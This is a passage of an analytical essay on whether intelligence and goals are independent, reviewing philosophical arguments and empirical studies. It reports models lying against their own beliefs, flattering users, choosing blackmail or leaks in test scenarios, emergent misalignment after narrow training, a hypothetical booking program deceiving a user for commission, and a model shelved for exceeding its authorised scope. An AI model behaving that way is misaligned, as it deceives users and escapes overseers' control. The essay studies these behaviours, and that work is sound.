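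Armstrong starts with the theoretical agent AIXI, which uses the same method whatever goal its rewards measure. Nobody can build AIXI, so he next imagines an agent with similarly unlimited resources and a goal *G*, which could be anything from curing malaria to making paperclips. This agent tries to design the best possible machine for achieving *G* in our world. Anyone who says that no capable machine with goal *G* could exist has to say that this agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail if it badly wanted such a machine and had a million years to work on it. Armstrong considers both claims extraordinarily strong.

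For machines about as capable as people, Armstrong points to the range of goals that people have. Saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists all have roughly the same kind of brain. People will also work hard at almost anything if threatened with death, and the threat doesn't change their abilities. Armstrong suggests building a similar threat into a machine. A simple program would check progress towards a goal *G* and punish the rest of the machine for falling short. It is debatable whether the whole machine would then have *G* as its final goal, or whether the threatened part would only comply while looking for a way to escape.

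His argument about oracles is more convincing. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. (A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds people at almost everything.) Suppose an ordinary machine with goal *G* has access to an oracle. The machine can ask what would result from each action it is considering and choose the one that best achieves *G*. Together, the machine and the oracle form a superintelligent system with goal *G*.

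Anyone who denies that any goal can go with any level of intelligence would have to explain why good predictions would stop working when an agent with the wrong goal uses them. A good flood forecast helps a town rescue its residents, but it also helps a burglar who wants to know when the houses will be empty.

Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved that people could build a capable machine for every goal, but he thinks his arguments make this much more likely to be true. He assumes that human-level AI is possible and that something in the machine can measure the goal. The second assumption may leave out some of what people care about.

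### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in the service of any goal and concludes that intelligence can serve any goal, which can look circular. Armstrong allows that the thesis may seem too obvious to defend, especially to someone who doesn't believe in moral facts, but replies that people do deny it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that an agent can be consistent only if it respects the freedom and well-being of all other agents, and at least one AI researcher has used this as a starting point for work on machine morality.

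A claim can be true by definition even if people deny it. A better reply is that the definition of running speed doesn't mention body weight, but it doesn't follow that a person of any weight can run at any speed. Likewise, a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention goals leaves open whether some fact about minds prevents a highly skilled mind from having certain goals. Armstrong's arguments are about whether there is such a fact.

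The charge is fairer against one of Bostrom's defences. Suppose there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will act on them. Bostrom says the thesis could still be true, because an agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack the faculty for understanding moral facts. This defence depends on leaving that faculty out of the definition of "intelligence". Someone who includes it will call the same agent less intelligent, even if they agree with Bostrom about everything the agent can do.

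*bostrom on superintelligence 1* describes a similar division between philosophers and economists. Some philosophers would call a man irrational if he most wanted to count all the blades of grass in the world. Economists generally don't assess what people want, only whether their preferences are consistent and they act on them. The orthogonality thesis would be partly false on Taylor's measure, which gives some goals lower scores than others. Whether the thesis is true therefore depends on how intelligence is defined as well as on facts about minds, so using it to choose a definition would be circular.

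### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle had separate words for the two things that people in this dispute call intelligence. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever aim a person has set. It deserves praise if the aim is noble and is mere cunning if the aim is bad. Aristotle concluded that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good character, because a bad character distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at.

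The skilled burglar is clever but not wise. The father who loses to his daughter at chess is certainly clever, but whether he is wise depends on whether losing is good for her. Anyone measuring his practical wisdom would have to judge whether it is.

Bostrom's "intelligence" is close to Aristotle's cleverness. Bostrom's thesis would be false of practical wisdom, which by definition can't go with bad aims. Most definitions of AGI also describe cleverness. A system that worked only to enrich a fraudster could still qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter, and none of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues score requires a system to have particular goals.

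The word "general" makes it less clear that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. An ordinary adult can ask whether what she is doing is worthwhile. If general intelligence includes everything an adult's mind can do, it seems to include this ability.

### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this ability to criticise a well-known argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second premise is the orthogonality thesis.

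The two philosophers think the premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind people have but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the word's meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

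Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier has orders and looks for good ways to carry them out. The general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that a chess program would become dangerous only if it could widen its view in this way, for example by realising that it could win more games if it controlled the electricity supply. They ask why a machine that can consider so much beyond the board would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth so much.

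Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that reflection would often change it. The machine needs some standard to judge whether another goal would be better. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it would compare how many paperclips it would produce by keeping that goal with how many it would produce by switching to, say, preserving ecosystems. Usually it would produce more by keeping its goal.

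One of Müller and Cannon's own examples fits this reply. They mention an adult who plays chess with a young child, sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. The father in the chess games does much the same, but he gives up winning because he cares more about his daughter's enjoyment, which already mattered to him before the game. If he had cared only about winning, it isn't obvious that thinking longer would have given him a reason to lose. Much of what people call reflecting on their goals is comparing goals they already have.

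Müller and Cannon could reply that people sometimes change even their deepest goals. Häggström thinks this is partly because people often don't know what their final goals are and try out several. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't discover that ecosystems were worth more by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if a machine switched for this reason, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is too convenient, because it would let him redescribe any change of final goal as no change.

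Häggström later admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Most of his case would also fail if what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true. It combines three claims: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent will act on it once it has learned it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but doesn't rule it out.

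Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent agent could think about its goals, but they go too far in reading the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom can accept that more intelligent agents reflect more, as long as they don't all have to reach the same conclusion. For their objection to succeed, Müller and Cannon would have to show that good reasoning leads agents with different starting goals to similar ones, and they don't. They acknowledge that they may be wrong, and that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still cause very great damage.

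### Goals that don't fit

Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". The clearest exceptions are goals about the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient may start at any level of intelligence, but it won't stay at a high one. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic has a true statement, now called its Gödel statement, that the rules can't prove. Armstrong uses this result in a stranger example, an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. If it becomes that being, it can't prove the statement. Goals can also be too complicated. An agent couldn't function intelligently if it needed five planets' worth of material to write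 down its goal, or twenty years each time it checked what the goal was.

Some goals may be too complicated for simple agents. A thermostat, for example, can't have justice as a goal. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* says that this kills the thesis "stone-dead", because a goal can't fit into a picture of the world that is too simple to represent it. But Bostrom already made this exception about memory when he introduced the thesis, and it doesn't restrict the goals of highly intelligent agents, which are the ones people worry about.

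An agent may also have good reasons to change its final goal. Häggström imagines that a stronger machine captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. The stronger machine offers to build and maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the stronger machine threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing will get it more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. In Bostrom's less dramatic examples, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter.

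An evaluator can still measure skill separately from goals, since she can measure the paperclip maker's skill before and after its goal changes. But an agent's goal today may be a poor guide to its goal next year.

### Possible, likely and unrelated

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind:

- **Possibility:** for almost any goal, there could be an agent that pursues it with great skill.
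- **Likelihood:** the ways people train AI systems tend to produce very capable agents with strange or harmful goals.
- **Growth:** an agent's goals have no effect on how intelligent it becomes.

A combination of goal and intelligence can be possible but very rare, just as a pack of cards can be in any order but a new one nearly always comes sorted by suit. Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly for possibility, and Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments justify.

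The claim about growth is false as stated. An agent that wants to become stupid will try to, and one that wants only to watch television has little reason to learn physics. People dispute how large such effects are and whether they favour some goals over others in the long run.

On April 30, 2026, the blogger lumpenspace argued in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* that the effects are large and all favour one goal, intelligence itself. The post accepts that a highly intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips, and that intelligence doesn't make anyone moral. But it predicts that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to beat those that value something like paperclips. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks aims such as acquiring resources and becoming more capable start as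 means and become final goals.

The proposed reason is that a machine built to make paperclips has extra work to do. As it learns more physics, its picture of the world changes, and it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in the new picture. A rival whose only goal is to become more intelligent has less of this work. Suppose each machine could double its resources every year, but the paperclip maker loses 2% of its total each year to the extra work. After a century, its rival would have about 7.5 times as much.

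The result depends heavily on the 2%, which is an invented figure. If the extra work took a fixed amount of effort instead, it would soon become negligible as the machine grew. The paperclip maker could also put off making paperclips and spend centuries gathering resources and improving itself, as its rival does. Lumpenspace concedes this, but doubts that the machine would still want paperclips after so much reflection, especially once it saw the goal was an accident of its training.

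Several readers objected that the post argues against a claim that isn't part of the thesis. They read even its strong form as a claim about design, that someone who understood intelligence deeply could build an agent for any achievable goal with no more difficulty than the goal itself creates. They said nobody thinks competition makes all goals equally likely. Lumpenspace replied that people do cite the thesis when they predict what goals real systems will have. Both sides seem to be right, because the thesis as these readers describe it is about what is possible, and Lumpenspace's reply is about its use in predicting what is likely.

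The readers also disagreed about whether new knowledge changes goals. One pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics. Another answered that losing faith in God can change what a person lives for. A third reader doubted that competition always favours intelligence, since ants do very well without much of it. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and would lose if they were.

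Lumpenspace concedes that one machine might win early, eliminate its competitors and keep whatever goal it happened to have, and calls this "the real crux". He replies that this machine would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because those needs give the machine a reason to stay intelligent but don't obviously give it a reason to value intelligence for its own sake.

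The post makes it plausible that some goals would be more common than others among very capable agents, but its evidence is mostly analogies with evolution and human history. It lists results that would count against its claim, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, describes a range of possibilities. An agent that reflects and improves might end up with almost any goal, with a single goal that every such agent reaches, or with one of a limited number of goals. The evidence so far doesn't rule out any of these.

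Even a strong tendency for intelligence and certain values to go together wouldn't make values part of the definition of intelligence. Taller people tend to weigh more, but we found that out by measuring height and weight separately. Testing lumpenspace's prediction likewise requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't give credit for wanting more intelligence. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, a very high score would be evidence of good values, but the evaluator would still calculate it in the same way.

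A more serious difficulty arises if agents don't divide neatly into separate parts for beliefs and values. Taylor has argued that they don't, and that some of what we call an agent's values will change as its understanding improves. It might then be unclear what it means for a real system to become more intelligent while its goal stays the same. This matters most when scoring agents by their own goals. An evaluator who supplies the tasks can ignore it, provided the system tries to do them.

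### The level of intelligence

Bostrom's thesis gives evaluators a good reason not to rate a machine as less intelligent just because they dislike its goals. If a paperclip maker and a staple maker predict and plan equally well, they are equally intelligent in his sense. But his thesis is about levels of intelligence, so it assumes there is some way to judge whether two agents with different goals are at the same level.

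Armstrong defines levels of intelligence by comparing machines with people. He calls a machine human-level if it can do any task at least as well as an average person, and his examples include writing ironic limericks and finding the best deal on Halloween costumes. A superhuman machine must do better than the best person at all or almost all tasks. For tasks with no clear scale, such as making art, he would expect most people to agree that the machine's work was among the very best. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could meet this standard, but it would have to make art that people like.

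## Checking whether human tasks require human values

A paperclip maker would have to know a great deal about people's tastes to make art they liked. Most of what people ask AI systems to do requires similar knowledge, because few requests state everything the person wants. A system that regularly misses what people leave unsaid will fail at a lot of ordinary work. This is the practical argument for connecting intelligence with human values. "Alignment is capability", a December 2025 essay, states the conclusion in its title. Alignment here means that a system does what people intend.

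If the argument is right, a test of general intelligence made up of human tasks also tests for human values, even if the evaluator meant to measure only skill.

### What requests leave unsaid

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives two examples in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She learned to program on a machine with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". If she mistyped an instruction, she could enter DWIM and the machine would try to infer what she meant, often successfully. In her other example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner that kept bumping into furniture connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished front-bumper collisions. The vacuum cleaner then always drove backwards, which satisfied both rules.

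Legg and Hutter's formula would give the vacuum cleaner full credit because it collected the reward. Its owner would say it hadn't done what it was meant to do. In cases like this, becoming more capable and becoming better aligned can look like the same improvement. A chess program that wins more games is a stronger player and also does more of what its programmer intended.

How much a request leaves unsaid depends on the task. Someone who asks for a computer-checkable proof of a stated theorem leaves out very little, while someone who asks for help planning a funeral leaves out nearly everything. So the strength of the practical argument depends on which tasks the evaluator has chosen, and it is much stronger for OpenAI's "economically valuable work" than for sequences of letters.

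### Mitchell and Russell in the Munk debate

In a podcast debate in February 2021, Russell argued for the motion that the pursuit of "true AI" is a major threat to humanity's existence (Munk Debates, *Be it resolved*, 2021), and Mitchell argued against it.

Mitchell imagined someone giving a general-purpose AI a simple task, and the machine using up all the energy in the universe to carry it out. She said this machine would lack common sense that people have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. A truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete.

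Russell replied that a powerful system could have goals that are good or bad for people, which is the orthogonality thesis. He also said that nobody knows how to write everything we mean by "good" into a single objective. According to the Computing Community Consortium's account of the debate, he compared AI developers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and family into gold. A developer who tells a system to maximise clicks on a web page makes a similar mistake, because the objective gives no weight to anything else.

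Mitchell's machine could have gone wrong in two ways. It might not have known that people would mind losing all the energy in the universe, and she would be right to call a machine with such a large gap in its knowledge unintelligent. Or it might have known this and carried on because its goal didn't include people. Her argument about common sense doesn't apply to the second case unless common sense includes caring about what people want.

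The two speakers also seem to have been discussing different stages of a machine's development. Mitchell was talking about instructions people give to a machine that is already intelligent, whereas Russell was talking about the objective developers build into it beforehand. A machine could become very good at interpreting instructions without revising that objective. Similarly, a salesman may understand that his employer set up a bonus to encourage good service, and still sell customers things they don't need because the bonus pays for sales.

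In her later essay for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell makes a different claim, which we can't answer by appealing to knowledge alone. She thinks people probably couldn't insert goals into a generally intelligent system, and that the system would have to develop them through its own social and cultural upbringing. Her evidence is that human intelligence is "deeply interconnected with our goals and values", and she says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence separate from them. Her caution is reasonable, but the evidence comes only from humans. It also doesn't show which values a machine would acquire from its upbringing, and many intelligent people acquire bad ones.

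### Booking a flight to a wedding

The difference between knowing what someone values and caring about it is easier to see in a small task. Suppose Ana's sister is getting married at noon on Saturday, and Ana tells a booking program, "Get me the cheapest flight to my sister's wedding." There are three flights.

| Flight | Price | Lands | Commission for the booking company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €60 | Saturday, 11 p.m. | None |
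| B | €110 | Friday, 6 p.m. | None |
| C | €140 | Friday, 5 p.m. | €15 |

A program that follows her request literally books flight A, and she misses the wedding. A second program has information that she wants to be at the ceremony, and its final goal is to get her what she wants, so it books flight B.

A third program has the same information about Ana as the second, but its final goal is to earn commission. If it predicts that she will compare prices, it books flight B, because she would stop using it if she caught it overcharging her. If it predicts that she won't, it books flight C and tells her this was the cheapest way to arrive in time.

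The practical argument explains why the first program is worse than the other two, but it doesn't show that a capable program has to be like the second rather than the third. The third program uses its understanding of Ana against her, since it can predict that she would notice a missed wedding but not an extra €30.

Supporters of the argument can reply that the third program is also bad at its job, because Ana asked for the cheapest suitable flight and didn't get it. They are right if "capable" means useful to Ana. But the program could have booked flight B, and does so whenever it expects her to check, so in Harding and Sharadin's sense it has the capability and also a propensity to overcharge. The reply is more persuasive for long jobs that nobody can supervise. If Ana let each program manage her money for a year, she might do better with an honest program that knew less about her.

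A system may do worse at some human tasks if it cares about everyone involved. A con artist who wants a convincing letter to a widow needs a program that understands what she values, such as her late husband's good name. A program that cared about her interests would refuse to write the letter. So even where a task seems to require values, the evaluator has to specify whether it requires those of the person making the request or those of the people it affects.

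### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

If capable systems had to care about what people value, their conduct should improve along with their abilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests into a single capability score, using the dimension along which the models differed most. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on tests that researchers use to measure safety. The correlation could range from −100%, if one ranking was the reverse of the other, to 100%, if the two were identical.

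| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that fit people's preferences | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving harmlessly in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the SAT and the ACT, two American school exams, correlate at 81.5% in mathematics. Knowledge of ethics was therefore very hard to tell apart from general ability in these models. However, the more capable models tended to behave worse in the games and to flatter users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may mostly measure ability, and that tests of how models tend to behave may measure something else.

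The MT-Bench result supports the practical argument, since the more capable models gave people more of what they liked. The sycophancy result makes that argument less reassuring, because a user who hears that her mistaken opinion is correct may be getting what she wants at that moment but may also want to know the truth.

These models are now old, and two tests of conduct are too few to establish a rule. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and propensity without measuring each new test.

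Later studies have found weaker relationships. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10, where 1 is perfect, between models' safety scores and their standing in a public ranking of chatbots. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two standard knowledge exams with two kinds of behaviour. Models that knew more did better at retail tasks involving a simulated user (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers extended the blackmail and leaks comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had really changed.

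The differences between individual models are more striking, with Mistral-Large choosing blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers could have similar exam scores but different safety scores. That fits the view that a model's conduct depends heavily on how its developer trains it, though their data can't establish the cause.

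Some of these scores measure conduct badly. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, counts a model as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails. In other tests, a wrong answer can look like bad conduct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a likely example in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 tests, and the accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. An overall correlation between "safety" and capability therefore depends a lot on which safety tests go into it.

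### What a model believes and what it says

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to test a model's knowledge and its conduct separately, using the same fact for both. They ask the model three times in neutral language about a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%), and if its answers are consistent, they treat them as its belief. They also give it a task in which a false statement about that fact would be convenient, such as writing a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. By their definition, the model lies if what it writes contradicts its belief. If it states a mistaken belief, they count it as inaccurate but not dishonest.

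The researchers tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. No model whose results they present was openly honest more than 46% of the time. Some of the remaining answers were evasive, which they don't count as lying. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (correlation 87.3%) but tended to be less honest (−59.9%).

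This is better evidence than most that knowing can be separated from caring, because the belief and the statement contradicting it come from the same model. However, the researchers used a language model to interpret the answers, and its final verdicts agreed with human labels only 86.4% of the time.

It is less clear what the lies show about a model's values. A model that writes a false press statement may be doing exactly what the user asked, including the unstated part of the request, which is that the figure should help the client. This is good service by the standard of the practical argument but deception by the standard of the newspaper's readers. The test uses the readers' standard, and most people would probably agree with it, but a low honesty score could come from too much obedience as easily as from indifference to the truth.

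### Changing conduct through narrow training

Correlational studies compare models that differ in many ways at once. An experiment can instead change one model's behavior and then test its abilities. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with hidden security flaws, and found that it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

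*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the effect after further training in three other areas. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training area eight times, for a total of 1,344 answers:

| Area of further training | Misaligned answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sport | 367 | 27.3% |

The researchers also took 50 pairs of ready-made answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured how much the training had changed their relative probability. The misaligned answer became relatively more likely in all 50 pairs for the medical and finance models and in 49 for the sports model. The pairs came from the medical model's own output, which probably made a shift easier to find in that model. Of ten other pairs, nine shifted in the same direction for each model.

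A high rate of misaligned answers doesn't show that a model has kept its abilities. Clumsy training can make a model worse at everything, and a confused model may give harmful advice even if its dispositions haven't changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier tests. Its test measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, compares each model with one that had similar but harmless training, and also measures ability, coherence and refusals. Across 8 models and 13 sets of training data, the paper found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

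*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually master the task they are training on before they become misaligned. In most cases, researchers could avoid the misalignment by stopping early and still keep more than 90% of the performance on that task. Two versions of one model, saved at different points in the same training run, can therefore have nearly the same skill at the task but behave very differently elsewhere.

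This covers only skill at the trained task. Stopping early also avoided a fall in truthfulness. A model that answers fewer questions truthfully may have lost knowledge, or it may have kept the knowledge but become more likely to give false answers. If it has lost knowledge, its ability has changed as well as its conduct.

Only 2 of the 12 open models in that study showed the effect consistently. Larger models tended to show it more severely (correlation 0.67). We would expect the opposite if ability protected models against the effect, but 12 models are a small sample.

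Emergent misalignment also gives Mitchell's side some support. Training a model to write faulty code changed its conduct in other areas too, so conduct in one area seems to be connected with conduct in others. If an engineer could swap a model's goals without affecting anything else, the training should have changed only its code. The connection is loose, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment was broad but uneven. It also reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions the model would later answer badly, so the result seems to depend on what the model was like to begin with.

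### Preferences that become more consistent

A model's behaviour could change even if it had no values, so some researchers look directly for something resembling a set of values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

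They then estimated how much each model valued each outcome. The estimates allow for some inconsistency, so the probability that a model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the average values the model places on the two outcomes, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the variances of those values, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1, the model picks the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time. If the averages are equal, it picks each outcome half the time.

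More capable models had more consistent preferences. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets.

Consistency is weak evidence of values, though. A program that always chose the description that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle, but it wouldn't care about parrots. Mazeika and colleagues have tests that this program would fail. For example, they check whether the value a model places on a gamble matches the average value of its possible results, and the match was closer in larger models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of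 the time.

These answers are still only stated preferences. A good novelist could answer 500 questions consistently as a miser without being one, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing might do something similar. Testing whether the preferences guide a model's behaviour would require tasks in which acting on them had a disadvantage.

Models' preferences also became more alike as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. Few people would endorse the values the models came to share, even though the convergence at first seems to fit the idea that intelligence leads to shared values. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. If so, it can give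 the answer people would approve of while its choices between pairs of options follow a different pattern.

### Two releases in 2026

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same Anthropic model, released with two levels of safeguards. If a user asks both for help with a dangerous task, one may answer while the other refuses. An evaluator who tested only the more restricted version could mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability or for one of the model's values. If a separate filter blocks the request, the refusal reflects Anthropic's decision about what that user should receive and doesn't show what the model would have done.

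OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). "Alignment is capability" describes this well as a claim about products, because a model that its developer won't release is no use to customers, however skilful it is. Whether it holds as a claim about skill depends on why the model exceeded its scope. The model may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, in which case better understanding might be enough to fix the problem. Or it may have understood the limits and ignored them, in which case a better grasp of what people want could make it harder to catch. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol left the same question open.
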